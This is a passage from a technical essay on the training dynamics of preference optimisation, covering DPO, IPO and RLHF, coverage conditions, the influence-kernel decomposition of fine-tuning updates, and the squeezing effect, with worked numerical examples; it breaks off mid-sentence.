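The outcomes have identical margins and losses, and each is the correct policy for some reward. Outcome D is correct if the third answer is hardly better than the disfavoured one, and outcome B is correct if the third answer is slightly better than the preferred one. A dataset containing only the original pair gives no evidence for either outcome.

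Asking labellers to compare the third answer with the preferred one would eventually show which outcome is right. They would choose the third answer about 40% of the time if outcome D were right and 52% of the time if outcome B were. These rates are fairly close, so it would take dozens of labels to tell them apart, yet the corresponding policies give the third answer 12% and 94.5% of the time. Because $\beta$ is 0.1, the formula raises the odds to the tenth power, which turns small differences in preference into large differences in probability.

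### Labels that never disagree

Chen and colleagues note that most preference datasets either use a single labeller or publish only the majority choice. Each pair then has a winner but no record of disagreement, as if $\alpha$ were 1. The optimal ratio becomes infinite, and the loss $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ has no minimum at any finite margin $m$, because it keeps falling towards zero as $m$ grows.

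The loss can get as close to zero as one likes while the third answer keeps nearly all the probability. With $\beta = 0.1$:

| Preferred | Disfavoured | Third | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.945 | 0.489 |
| 0.001 | $10^{-23}$ | about 0.999 | 0.008 |
| 0.001 | $10^{-43}$ | about 0.999 | 0.00008 |

Long answers normally have probabilities this small. In the last two rows, the preferred answer has a fiftieth of its original probability, and lowering the disfavoured answer's probability is enough to reduce the loss by a factor of 100.

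The infinite margin and the undetermined third answer are separate problems. If ten people label the pair and six of them choose the preferred answer, the loss reaches its minimum at a finite margin, $\beta m = \log 1.5$. The preferred answer is then 5.8 times as likely as the disfavoured one, but the third answer can still have any probability between 0 and 1.

Azar and colleagues, who proposed IPO, were concerned about the infinite margin. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) explains their argument. If one answer always beats another, its reward under the Bradley–Terry model must be infinitely higher. The optimal policy then gives the losing answer zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$, so the penalty for leaving the reference model no longer restrains the policy. The same problem arises when a pair has only one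 label, even if labellers would disagree about which answer is better.

Azar and colleagues started from a more general objective, which rewards an answer for $\Psi(p)$, where $p$ is its chance of beating a rival and $\Psi$ is any function that doesn't decrease. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the solution:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi(p(y \succ y'))\big]\right)$$

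Here $\mu$ is the distribution of rival answers $y'$, and $p(y \succ y')$ is the probability that a labeller prefers $y$. Choosing $\Psi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ recovers the optimum of RLHF and DPO when preferences follow Bradley–Terry. This $\Psi$ goes to infinity as $p$ approaches 1. IPO instead uses $\Psi(p) = p$, which never exceeds 1, so the ratio between two answers' probabilities can change by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a synthetic experiment by Azar and colleagues in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

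For a dataset of pairs, IPO's loss is the squared difference between the margin and a target of $1/(2\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, which in the invented example makes the preferred answer about 14.8 times as likely as the disfavoured one. Probabilities of 0.80, 0.054 and 0.146 for the preferred, disfavoured and third answers meet this target, and so do 0.05, 0.003 and 0.947. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the general criticism that IPO controls the ratio between two answers without keeping either answer's own probability near its reference value. IPO stops the margin from growing without limit but doesn't determine the third answer's probability, which is consistent with the rise of "Yes" in the one-token IPO experiment.

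IPO's optimum also depends on which answers are compared. An answer's score is its average win rate against the answers it is compared with, so the score can rise if the dataset contains weaker ones. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses this formula to separate the effect of the sampling strategy from that of the reference model. Under the ideal conditions for DPO, by contrast, how often each comparison appears does not affect the minimum.

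Fisch and colleagues generalise the single-pair result to a whole dataset, assuming that no answer appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate adjustable parameter for every answer. The loss then approaches its minimum only if each preferred answer becomes infinitely more likely than its disfavoured partner, relative to the reference model. This happens if the total probability of the disfavoured answers falls to zero and every preferred answer keeps some probability, however little. The preferred answers need not gain any of the freed probability, and answers absent from the dataset can take almost all of it.

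Changing $\beta$ doesn't alter this conclusion, although Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that it can slow the approach to such a policy. They argue that their assumptions are closer to practice than they look, because datasets usually contain one or very few labels per pair and models have far more parameters than there are pairs. But giving every answer its own parameter rules out generalisation, which in a real network links the probabilities of different answers.

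### Answers that the data do not cover

Reinforcement learning can restrict the third answer more than DPO does. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) compares DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that developers traditionally used for RLHF. It proves that any policy that solves the reinforcement learning problem for the best-fitting reward model also minimises the DPO loss. The reverse is false, because some policies that minimise the DPO loss favour answers that are missing from the dataset and that the reinforcement learning solution avoids. The paper attributes the problem to the narrow range of answers in preference data, and warns that a learned reward model may also overrate answers outside that range.

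The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore depends on the reward model. A single pair determines neither the reward nor the probability of the third answer, so the reward model has to generalise from its training to assign the reward. The policy is then unique. If the reward is 0.53, reinforcement learning will correctly converge to outcome B.

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) study how broad a range of answers the data must cover for DPO to work. Their global coverage condition requires a constant $C$ such that no policy under consideration makes any answer more than $C$ times as likely as it is in the data. They mostly assume that the pairs come from the reference model, so the data follow its probabilities. In the invented example, the pair is fixed and the third answer never appears in the data, so no finite $C$ exists.

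In earlier counterexamples, the reward implied by DPO could be badly wrong. Song and colleagues show that coverage matters even when this reward is almost exactly right on the data. Suppose the reference model gives nonzero probability to only two answers, and the implied reward of each is 0.01 too low. With $\beta = 0.1$, each gets $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%, of the probability it should have. The remaining 10% or so must go to a third answer that the reference model never gives. The KL penalty in $J$ then becomes infinite, so the policy is as bad as possible by that measure. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO.

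A softmax never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so a real language model avoids the literal infinity, but this doesn't help much. When global coverage holds, Song and colleagues bound DPO's shortfall from the best policy by a multiple of $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the implied reward. If the model can represent every distribution, $C$ must be at least one divided by the probability of the least likely answer. Even the SFT example answers described earlier had probabilities of around $10^{-39}$, so $C$ would be at least $10^{39}$ and the bound would be useless.

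RLHF needs less coverage if the reward model's scores are bounded. Song and colleagues show that if no score exceeds $R$ in absolute value, the trained policy stays within a KL divergence of $2R/\beta$ from the reference model, so only policies in that range need coverage. They caution that the constant can be very large even there. Barla, Nevali and colleagues obtain a guarantee that depends on covering only a single policy (*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, 2026). Their method trains several DPO-like models on separate parts of the data and favours answers on which they agree. The proof is for a tabular setting, in which every answer has its own entry.

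### When answers share parameters

When answers share parameters, training on some of them can determine the probability of another that is not in the data. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three answers, whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The model computes each logit as a weighted sum of the two features, so the logit of the middle answer is always halfway between the other two. All three answers start with a probability of one third, and the data contain only comparisons between the first answer and the middle one.

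Suppose labellers prefer the middle answer to the first, and training raises its logit by 1 relative to the first. The last answer's logit must then rise by 2. The probabilities become 0.09 for the first answer, 0.24 for the middle and 0.67 for the last. The preferred answer loses probability, and an answer outside the data gains it. (The reward weights printed in the paper make the first answer the best, which would reverse this result. The calculation here uses the preference that produces the behaviour the paper describes.)

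If the true reward follows the same pattern as the features, the last answer is the best and the model has generalised correctly. Song and colleagues found this in a synthetic experiment with 100 answers and 16 features. They generated 10,000 preference pairs from the first 50 answers and left the best answer out of the data. Both DPO and reinforcement learning lowered the average log-probability of the preferred answers and raised that of the best one.

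A second experiment used 500 answers without the shared features and again took all the pairs from the first half. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen answers, although their rewards were random and the data contained no information about them. The same loss can therefore move probability to unseen answers whether or not the data contains evidence that they are better.

Sharing parameters can also lead to the wrong answer. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, consider a network that can't represent the optimal policy for the true reward. They show that DPO then finds the closest reward the network can represent, and that the measure of closeness gives more weight to pairs that labellers compare more often, so these frequencies now affect the minimum.

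Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a model with one adjustable number $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta = \frac{1}{Z}\,(e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1)$$

The model starts at $\theta = 0$, with all answers equally likely, and can make the first answer more likely only by making the second less likely. Suppose almost all the comparisons are between the first and third answers. Labellers usually prefer the first, so training increases $\theta$. With $\beta = 10$, $\theta$ approaches 0.1, which raises the first answer's probability from 0.333 to 0.367 and lowers the second's from 0.333 to 0.301. Because the second answer is the best of the three, the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.97. If most of the comparisons were between the first and second answers, $\theta$ would decrease and the best answer would become more likely.

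Gopalan and colleagues assume unlimited data and exact minimisation, so neither noise nor a poor optimiser caused the failure. Their general analysis assumes a large $\beta$, which keeps the policy close to the reference model. The reference model gives every answer a probability of one third, so global coverage also holds, with $C = 3$. The failure doesn't contradict the guarantee of Song and colleagues, because that guarantee is useful only if the implied reward is nearly right on the data, and the network here can't produce such a reward.

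Fisch and colleagues treat language models as having too many parameters relative to the number of training pairs, while Gopalan and colleagues treat them as having too few relative to the number of possible prompts and answers. These analyses are compatible, because a model with billions of parameters may be able to fit every label and still be unable to represent every distribution. Many solutions then fit the training pairs, but the structure of the network rules some of them out.

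### What an average over the reference model implies

The identity in *From r to Q* implies that the reference model's samples must lose log-probability on average, and so must preferred answers that resemble them. Probability therefore shifts from the training data to extrapolated answers, and the paper suggests that this shift could cause overfitting.

Song and colleagues object to treating the preferred answers alone as typical samples, and find it more realistic that both answers in a pair come from the reference model. The identity still gives an exact result in that case. Let $\Delta^+$ be the average change in log-probability of the preferred answers, and $M$ the average margin. The preferred and disfavoured answers together are now ordinary samples from the reference model, so their combined average change equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. It follows that

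$$\Delta^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}M - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

Preferred answers lose log-probability on average only if the divergence is more than half the margin. Training can make preferred answers more likely if it widens the margin without changing the probabilities of other answers much.

Neither version shows which answers gain probability. The identity holds for every policy, whether or not the policy minimises the loss, so it can't be used to tell a useful change from a harmful one. In the invented example, the average change in log-probability under the reference model is negative for both outcome D (−1.37) and outcome B (−1.97).

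### Choosing among the solutions

Equilibrium analysis can sometimes explain third answers. When the model has few enough parameters, as in the examples with shared features and with a single $\theta$, the minimum determines exactly which answer gains. If the minimum leaves several possibilities, we can choose between them with an additional rule.

One plausible rule is to take the policy closest to the reference model, but the result depends on how one measures closeness. Consider every policy in the invented example that makes the preferred answer ten times as likely as the disfavoured one:

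| Quantity to minimise | Preferred | Disfavoured | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the penalty in RLHF | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the divergence in the identity | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The RLHF penalty is smaller for raising the probability of the third answer, which was already common, than for raising that of the preferred answer, which started at only 0.05. Reversing the divergence gives outcome A and leaves the third answer's probability unchanged. A developer who adds a penalty for moving away from the reference model may therefore still get the third answer most of the time.

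DPO's loss contains neither rule. The solution that training moves towards depends on the starting point, the network and the optimiser, and none of these appears in the description of the minimum for a model with unlimited freedom. The minimum also doesn't explain the order in which outputs change. In the one-token experiment by Razin and colleagues, OLMo-1B first shifted probability to "Yes" and later to other spellings of "No", and the loss fell throughout. Knowing that the possible final policies include both kinds of answer wouldn't tell us that "Yes" would come first.

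### Trained models and the ranking of pairs

Training may also stop far from any minimum. Chen and colleagues tested this by measuring ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the disfavoured one. Most of the preference-trained models they examined, which included both RLHF and DPO models, scored below 60% on common preference datasets.

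They also used the ratio formula to calculate the accuracy each model would reach if training were perfect. On validation data from AlpacaFarm, four models ranked 53% or 54% of pairs correctly when the researchers divided each log-probability by the answer's length. The corresponding ideal accuracies, taking the median over a range of $\beta$ values, were between 73% and 98%. Without the division, the models ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs correctly. Length partly explains this drop, since preferred answers tend to be longer and every extra token lowers an answer's probability.

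Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. In the main Pythia run, when the validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked in the wrong order. Training had mostly widened the gap between the two responses in pairs that the model already ranked correctly. Accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

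Much of this is due to the reference model. DPO measures improvement relative to it, so a pair's loss can fall while the disfavoured answer remains more likely than the preferred one. If the reference model makes the disfavoured answer $e^c$ times as likely as the preferred one, the order changes only when the pair's loss reaches $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. In the invented example the ratio is 10, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss must fall from 0.693 to 0.585. For long answers whose log-probabilities differ by $c = 50$, it must fall to 0.007.

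A model that ranks answers poorly can still write good ones. Early in a Pythia DPO run, ranking accuracy rose along with the win rate, which is how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers to a baseline's. As the weights moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. In *Misleading Endpoints*, a talk on training dynamics, Chen describes a case where the theoretically optimal policy differs dramatically from the fully trained model, and explains the difference by following separate parts of the training data through the run.

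## How one training step changes answers it was not trained on

A training step on one prompt and answer changes parameters that the model also uses for every other prompt and answer. Ren and Sutherland derive a formula that estimates how a training step on an example $x_u$ changes the model's prediction for an observed example $x_o$, which can be the same as $x_u$.

Take first a model that outputs a single token from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. Let $z(x)$ be its list of logits on input $x$, and $J(x)$ the matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each parameter on each logit. The loss depends on the parameters only through the logits on $x_u$, so the chain rule splits a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ into two factors:

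$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\, J(x_u)^\top G(x_u)$$

Here $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. If the step is small, the logits on $x_o$ change by about $J(x_o)\,\Delta\theta$. A further matrix, $A$, converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities, which gives

$$\Delta \log \pi(x_o) \approx -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u), \qquad K(x_o,x_u) = J(x_o)\,J(x_u)^\top$$

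The left-hand side is a list of $V$ numbers, one for each token that the model could output on $x_o$.

### The push, the kernel and the normalisation

$G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. For SFT it equals $\pi(x_u) - e_y$, where $e_y$ is 1 for the training example's token $y$ and 0 for all others. Because $G$ enters the update with a minus sign, it raises the logit of $y$ in proportion to $1 - \pi(y)$ and lowers the logit of every other token in proportion to that other token's probability. $G$ shrinks as the model learns the example.

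$K$ is the influence kernel, also called the empirical neural tangent kernel. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ measures how much pushing logit $j$ at $x_u$ changes logit $i$ at $x_o$. It is large when the two logits depend on the parameters in similar ways and near zero when they do so in unrelated ways. Ren and Sutherland treat the Frobenius norm of $K$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, as a measure of how similar the two examples are for the model.

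$A$ is the softmax's normalisation, $I - \mathbf{1}\pi(x_o)^\top$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, describes it as a centring operation. It subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each logit's change. If every logit rises by the same amount, the result is zero, because an equal shift leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. A token can also gain probability when its own logit doesn't change, if the weighted average change is negative.

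The invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose each of the three answers has its own freely adjustable logit, so that $K$ is the identity matrix, and take one SFT step on the preferred answer:

| | Preferred | Disfavoured | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the step | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Change in logit, divided by $\eta$ | +0.95 | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| Change in log-probability, divided by $\eta$ | +1.355 | −0.095 | −0.045 |

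The weighted average of the logit changes is −0.405, and subtracting it from each entry in the second row gives the third row. The preferred answer's probability rises by a large proportion because it starts so low, while the other two answers each lose a small share of their probability.

### Small steps and real optimisers

These figures are accurate only for small steps. With $\eta = 0.1$, the formula predicts that the preferred answer's log-probability will rise by 0.136, and the exact rise is 0.135. With $\eta = 1$, it predicts that the disfavoured answer's log-probability will fall by 0.095, but the exact fall is 0.171.

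In a real network, the error in the first-order approximation grows with $\eta^2$ and with the squared size of $J(x_u)$. Fine-tuning uses small learning rates (Ren and Sutherland used $5 \times 10^{-7}$ when comparing SFT with DPO), but the effects of billions of parameters add up in a large model, so a small $\eta$ doesn't guarantee a small error. Ren accepts that the neglected terms can matter over a long run, but argues that the first-order term dominates over one or a few steps.

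The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam or a close relative. Adam averages recent gradients and rescales the step for each parameter separately. The rescaling would insert another matrix between $J(x_o)$ and $J(x_u)^\top$ in the kernel, which can change which examples count as similar. Because of the averaging, a step on one example also depends on gradients from earlier ones. Ren acknowledges that the analysis has no equivalent of momentum and suggests adding it in future work. Until then, the formula is more reliable for predicting the direction of effects in such runs than their size.

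### Learning a 4 raises "4" on a 9

Ren and Sutherland illustrate the kernel with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and LeNet, a small image classifier. They trained LeNet for one step on an image of a 4, using a large learning rate to make the effects visible. The probability of the label "4" rose for other images of a 4, and also for an image of a 9, where that label is wrong. The predictions hardly changed for an image that looked very different, such as a 0. The push $G$ was the same in all three cases, so the differences came mainly from $K$.

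Training steps on images of a 9 also raise the probability of the label "9" on images of a 4, even though no training example labels a 4 as a 9. This happens because the network represents the two digits similarly. The effects accumulate, and during training the network gives "9" noticeably more probability on images of a 4 than it gives most other wrong labels. The same happens with 5 and 3, and with 8 and 5. Ren adds that the pattern gradually disappears as the network converges, so someone who examined only the final classifier would miss it.

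Accumulated influence can also make a prediction change direction during training. Ren trained a small network on synthetic data with three classes and known correct probabilities. On an example with a misleading label, the prediction first moved towards the correct probabilities and later turned towards the label, although the data and loss function stayed the same. Early on, many similar examples with better labels moved the prediction towards the correct probabilities. As the network learned those examples, their influence faded, and the example's own label began to have the stronger effect.

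### From one token to a whole answer

For answers of many tokens, teacher forcing keeps the calculation manageable, because the text before each token is fixed in advance. Ren and Sutherland join the prompt and the answer into a single input, $\chi$. The model computes the logits for every position of the answer at once, and a causal mask stops each position from using later tokens. The change at position $m$ of the observed answer is then

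$$[\Delta \log \pi(\chi_o)]_m \approx -\eta \sum_l A_m(\chi_o)\, K_{m,l}(\chi_o,\chi_u)\, G_l(\chi_u)$$

where $l$ runs over the positions of the training answer. Every position in the training answer can affect every position in the observed one. Picking out the entry for the observed answer's actual token at each position, and adding these up, gives the change in that answer's log-probability.

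The kernel now compares partial answers as well as prompts, so we can use it to study how training on one answer to a prompt affects a different answer to the same prompt, as with the third answer. But we have to choose which answer to examine beforehand, because the formula gives the change only for text we supply. It doesn't identify which of the enormous number of possible answers gains most.

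### DPO's two opposed pushes

DPO trains on two answers at once, so the formula gains a second term:

$$[\Delta \log \pi(\chi_o)]_m \approx -\eta\, A_m(\chi_o)\Big(\sum_l K_{m,l}(\chi_o,\chi^+)\,G^+_l - \sum_l K_{m,l}(\chi_o,\chi^-)\,G^-_l\Big)$$

$$G^+_l = \beta(1-a)\big(\pi_l(\chi^+) - e_{y^+_l}\big), \qquad G^-_l = \beta(1-a)\big(\pi_l(\chi^-) - e_{y^-_l}\big), \qquad a = \sigma(\beta m)$$

In the last expression, $m$ is again the margin of the pair. Each bracket has the same form as the SFT push, so DPO acts like SFT on the preferred answer combined with SFT in reverse on the disfavoured one. The factor $\beta(1-a)$ from the DPO gradient scales both and shrinks as the margin grows. Since $a$ depends on the two complete answers, every token in the pair gets the same scaling.

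Apart from this scaling, the pushes on preferred and disfavoured tokens are both proportional to $1 - \pi$. The push on a preferred token therefore fades as the token becomes more likely, while the push on a disfavoured token grows towards its full strength as the token becomes less likely. Only the factor $\beta(1-a)$ counteracts this growth, and it shrinks slowly when $\beta$ is small.

Other preference losses produce pushes of the same form. In IPO, for instance, their scale depends on how far the margin is from its target.

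### A run that stops early

In the invented example, both answers are single tokens that follow the same prompt, so the model computes their probabilities from the same logits. The terms in $\pi$ then cancel:

$$-\eta\,(G^+ - G^-) = \eta\beta(1-a)\,(e_{y^+} - e_{y^-})$$

If the logits can be adjusted freely, each step adds $\delta$ to the preferred answer's logit and subtracts $\delta$ from the disfavoured answer's. The effects on the third answer's logit cancel, so it does not change. Ren notes the same cancellation for any pair of tokens that share a context.

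A single small update raises the third answer's probability above its initial 0.45 because $A$ subtracts the probability-weighted average logit change from each answer's logit change. At the start, this average is $(0.05 - 0.50)\,\delta$, or $-0.45\delta$. The log-probabilities therefore change by $+1.45\delta$ for the preferred answer, $-0.55\delta$ for the disfavoured one and $+0.45\delta$ for the third.

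Let $s$ be the total added to the preferred logit so far, which is also the total subtracted from the disfavoured one. The three probabilities are then in the ratio $e^s : 10e^{-s} : 9$, and the margin is $2s$. With $\beta = 0.1$:

| $s$ | Preferred | Disfavoured | Third | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.363 | 0.538 | 0.644 |
| 1 | 0.177 | 0.239 | 0.585 | 0.598 |
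| 2.30 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.450 | 0.489 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.0004 | 0.057 | 0.313 |

The third answer overtakes the disfavoured one when $s$ passes $\log(10/9)$, about 0.11, and the preferred answer overtakes the third when $s$ passes $\log 9$, about 2.20. With a learning rate of 1, the third answer ranks first from the third step until about the fiftieth.

Suppose a developer stops the run at $s = 1$. The loss has fallen, the preferred answer is three and a half times as likely as before, and the disfavoured answer has lost more than half its probability. But the model now gives the third answer 58% of the time, and would give it every time if the developer always took the most likely answer. This happens even though the optimisation is working correctly, because the disfavoured answer has lost probability faster than the preferred answer, which started at only 0.05, could gain it.

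A longer run solves the problem. The model reaches outcome A at $s = 2.30$. This result follows from the starting point and the separate logits, and the loss alone doesn't determine it. By $s = 5$ the third answer has fallen to 6%.

The turning point comes at $s = 1.15$, when the preferred and disfavoured answers are equally likely. Each small step changes the third answer's log-probability by $\delta$ times the difference between the disfavoured answer's probability and the preferred answer's, so the third answer gains while the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. This phase could matter in practice, because Chen and colleagues found that DPO corrected few of the wrongly ordered pairs before overfitting began. However, their answers were long, and giving each answer its own logit is a poor way to model long answers.

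This simple model can't explain two features of the measurements. In the model, the preferred answer gains probability at every step, so displacement can't occur. If there were several answers besides the preferred and rejected ones, they would all gain in the same proportion, so the model also can't explain why "Yes" gained more than other tokens when Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never". Explaining either result requires a kernel that links different answers, or pairs whose tokens follow different earlier text so that the two pushes no longer cancel.

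### What rises and falls during SFT

The kernel's effects are simpler to study in SFT, which has only one push. Ren and Sutherland used Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion. They trained the models on 5,000 random examples from either Anthropic-HH, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, or UltraFeedback. SFT used only the prompts and the preferred answers.

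To observe answers outside the training data, the researchers took 500 of the training prompts and assembled 14 types of answer to each. The set included:

- the model's own answer before fine-tuning
- the preferred and disfavoured answers, with three rewordings of each
- preferred answers to other questions, some from the training set and some from the test set
- an unrelated English sentence
- two kinds of scrambled text, one of them the preferred answer with its words in random order

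One rewording came from the model itself. ChatGPT wrote the other two, keeping the meaning but changing the format in one, and keeping the format but changing the meaning in the other. Every 25 updates, or 100 training examples, the researchers measured the average log-probability of each type. The trends were similar across models:

| Answer, scored after the original prompt | Log-probability during SFT |
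|---|---|
| Preferred answer | Rises throughout |
| Preferred answer to another training question | Rises throughout, more slowly |
| Disfavoured answer, ChatGPT rewordings of the preferred answer, preferred answer to a test question, unrelated sentence | Rises slightly, then falls |
| Scrambled text | Falls throughout |

Ren and Sutherland attribute these curves to two opposing effects. Training on the preferred answer raises the probability of similar answers through the kernel. It also lowers the probability of other answers, because the probabilities of all answers must sum to one. The probability of the unrelated sentences began to fall earlier than that of the answers to test questions. This fits the explanation, because the test answers are conversational, like the training data, while most of the unrelated sentences are descriptions.

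The explanation of the turning point is less complete. The researchers attribute it to $G$ shrinking as the model learns the preferred answer, which weakens the upward pressure on similar answers. But the predicted change is proportional to $G$, so shrinking $G$ without changing its direction would weaken the downward pressure equally. For a rise to become a fall, the direction of $G$ must change, or $K$ or $A$ must change. This could happen if the model first learns patterns that the preferred answer shares with most English text, and then learns patterns specific to that answer.

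The scrambled text raises a similar difficulty. Ren and Sutherland expected the kernel between it and the preferred answer to be very small, leaving only the downward pressure. In the formula, however, a small kernel weakens the step's downward effect as well as its upward one. If training barely influenced the scrambled text, its log-probability would stay roughly the same, but it fell steadily.

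Changing the training answer is a better test of the kernel's role. When the researchers trained on preferred answers, ChatGPT's rewordings of those answers lost probability more slowly than the model's own initial answer did, while rewordings of the disfavoured answers fell about as fast as the initial answer. When they trained Pythia 1.4B on the disfavoured answers instead, the pattern reversed. A general drift of the model wouldn't produce this reversal, so the upward pull depends on which answer the model is learning.

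A model can treat answers as similar even when their meanings differ. When Ren and Sutherland trained on one type of ChatGPT-written answer, the other types of ChatGPT-written answer also became more likely, even those with a very different meaning. They suggest that a language model's favourite phrases may act as a fingerprint. Someone reading a training pair may therefore be unable to predict which other answers it will make more likely.

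The evidence is mixed on whether SFT is more sensitive to format or to meaning. Rewordings that kept the format usually had higher probabilities than those that kept the meaning, which the researchers take to suggest that SFT may be more sensitive to format. But a high probability can simply reflect wording that is easy to predict. The difference between training prompts and held-out prompts was larger for the rewordings that kept the meaning, which suggests more sensitivity to meaning.

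### Answers to the wrong question

During SFT, answers to other training questions steadily become more probable after the observed prompt, even though the training data never pair them with it. This is the SFT result closest to the puzzle of the third answer. Ren and Sutherland identify two causes. The first is training on the correct answer to the observed prompt, which resembles the other answers in style. The second, probably stronger, is training on those other answers after their own prompts. Only the first cause applies to answers to test questions, and their probability eventually falls.

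The researchers link this to hallucination, in which a model states false things fluently. After SFT, a model might answer one question with phrases or facts it learned for another. Ren connects this to a type of hallucination described by Ravichander and colleagues, in which a model takes a statement out of the context where it made sense. In one example, a user asks for Python code to calculate an F1 score with scikit-learn, and the model imports a function called "fscore" that the library doesn't contain. The name could have come from informal discussions of the F1 score in the training data.

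Ren calls this explanation hypothetical, and the measurements are far from confirming it. The log-probability of a complete wrong answer rises under teacher forcing, but this doesn't establish that the models wrote such answers, or parts of them, more often when generating text freely. An answer whose probability starts at $10^{-70}$ can become a billion times more likely and still never appear. To test the link, researchers would need to sample answers after SFT and check them for material from other training examples.

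### How stable the kernel is

To apply the formula to a whole run, Ren and Sutherland assume only that relative influences stay stable. Some theories of very wide networks assume that the kernel itself is constant, which Ren and Sutherland consider too strong for fine-tuning. Ren restates the weaker assumption in terms of ranking, so the influence of a 4 on a 9 may double, for example, as long as it remains larger than the influence of a 4 on a 0.

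The researchers checked this directly on MNIST. They chose 20 images of each digit, calculated the kernel for every pair of the 200 images after each pass through the data, and averaged its norm for each pair of digits. The norms changed considerably over 1,000 passes, but the ranking of the digit pairs by norm was mostly stable after roughly the first 30. The researchers compare the late part of the run, when the kernel changes slowly, to fine-tuning. The comparison is loose, because fine-tuning usually gives a language model new data, while the late passes on MNIST repeat images that the network already classifies well.

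For language models, the full kernel is too large to calculate routinely. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives it 2.5 billion entries for each pair of positions in the two answers. Ren and Sutherland instead used the inequality

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta\log\pi\rVert^2}{\lVert A\rVert^2\,\lVert G\rVert^2} \le \eta^2\lVert K\rVert^2$$

which follows from the decomposition if one ignores the higher-order terms. The left-hand side requires only probabilities, and it gives a lower bound on the size of the kernel. They tracked this bound for different types of answer during SFT on five kinds of text and during DPO, and found it relatively stable.

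This is much weaker evidence than the MNIST check. A lower bound can stay level while the kernel itself changes. The bound is also calculated from changes in log-probability, which the kernel is supposed to explain, so it isn't an independent measurement. Finally, a norm has no sign, so it can't show the direction of an influence. Training on ordinary English gave high values for scrambled text, especially late in fine-tuning, and the researchers had to track the average direction of the changes separately to see that this influence was negative. The result confirms that the probability of scrambled text falls because training strongly lowers it, and not because the kernel has little effect on it.

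Researchers could test the assumption more directly without computing the whole kernel. For one observed answer, the product of $A$, $K$ and $G$ reduces to the dot product of the gradient of that answer's log-probability and the gradient of the training loss. Researchers could calculate this dot product for selected pairs of answers at several points in a run to check whether the ranking of influences holds. They could also compare it with the measured changes to see how much the optimiser and the neglected terms matter.

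## Pushing an answer down: the squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland proposed the squeezing effect to explain where the probability went in their DPO runs. When training pushes down an answer that was already unlikely, the softmax moves probability from nearly all other answers to the most likely one. The negative gradient alone produces this effect, so the easiest way to study it is to leave out the preferred answer and push down a single answer.

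### One negative step on one softmax

Ren and Sutherland analyse a classifier with a fixed feature vector $\phi$, a trainable output layer that turns $\phi$ into logits, and a softmax. An SFT step on answer $y$ changes the logits by $-h(p - e_y)$, where $p$ is the list of current probabilities and $h$ is the learning rate times the squared length of $\phi$. Reversing the sign pushes $y$ down instead:

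$$\Delta z_y = -h(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_j = +h\,p_j \quad (j \neq y)$$

The logit of $y$, the target of the step, falls. Every other logit rises in proportion to that answer's current probability.

Ren explains these rises by treating the softmax as a fraction. A step can reduce $p_y$ by shrinking the numerator, $e^{z_y}$, or by increasing the denominator, the sum of all the exponentials. Raising logit $j$ slightly increases the denominator in proportion to $e^{z_j}$, so raising the highest logit increases it the most. A gradient step follows the steepest direction, so it raises that logit the most.

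A higher logit doesn't guarantee a higher probability, because we still have to subtract the weighted average logit change, as in the influence decomposition. Here that average is $h(S - p_y)$, where $S = \sum_k p_k^2$, so to first order

$$\Delta \log p_i \approx h\,(p_i + p_y - S) \quad (i \neq y), \qquad \Delta \log p_y \approx -h\,(1 + S - 2p_y)$$

An answer other than the target therefore gains probability only if

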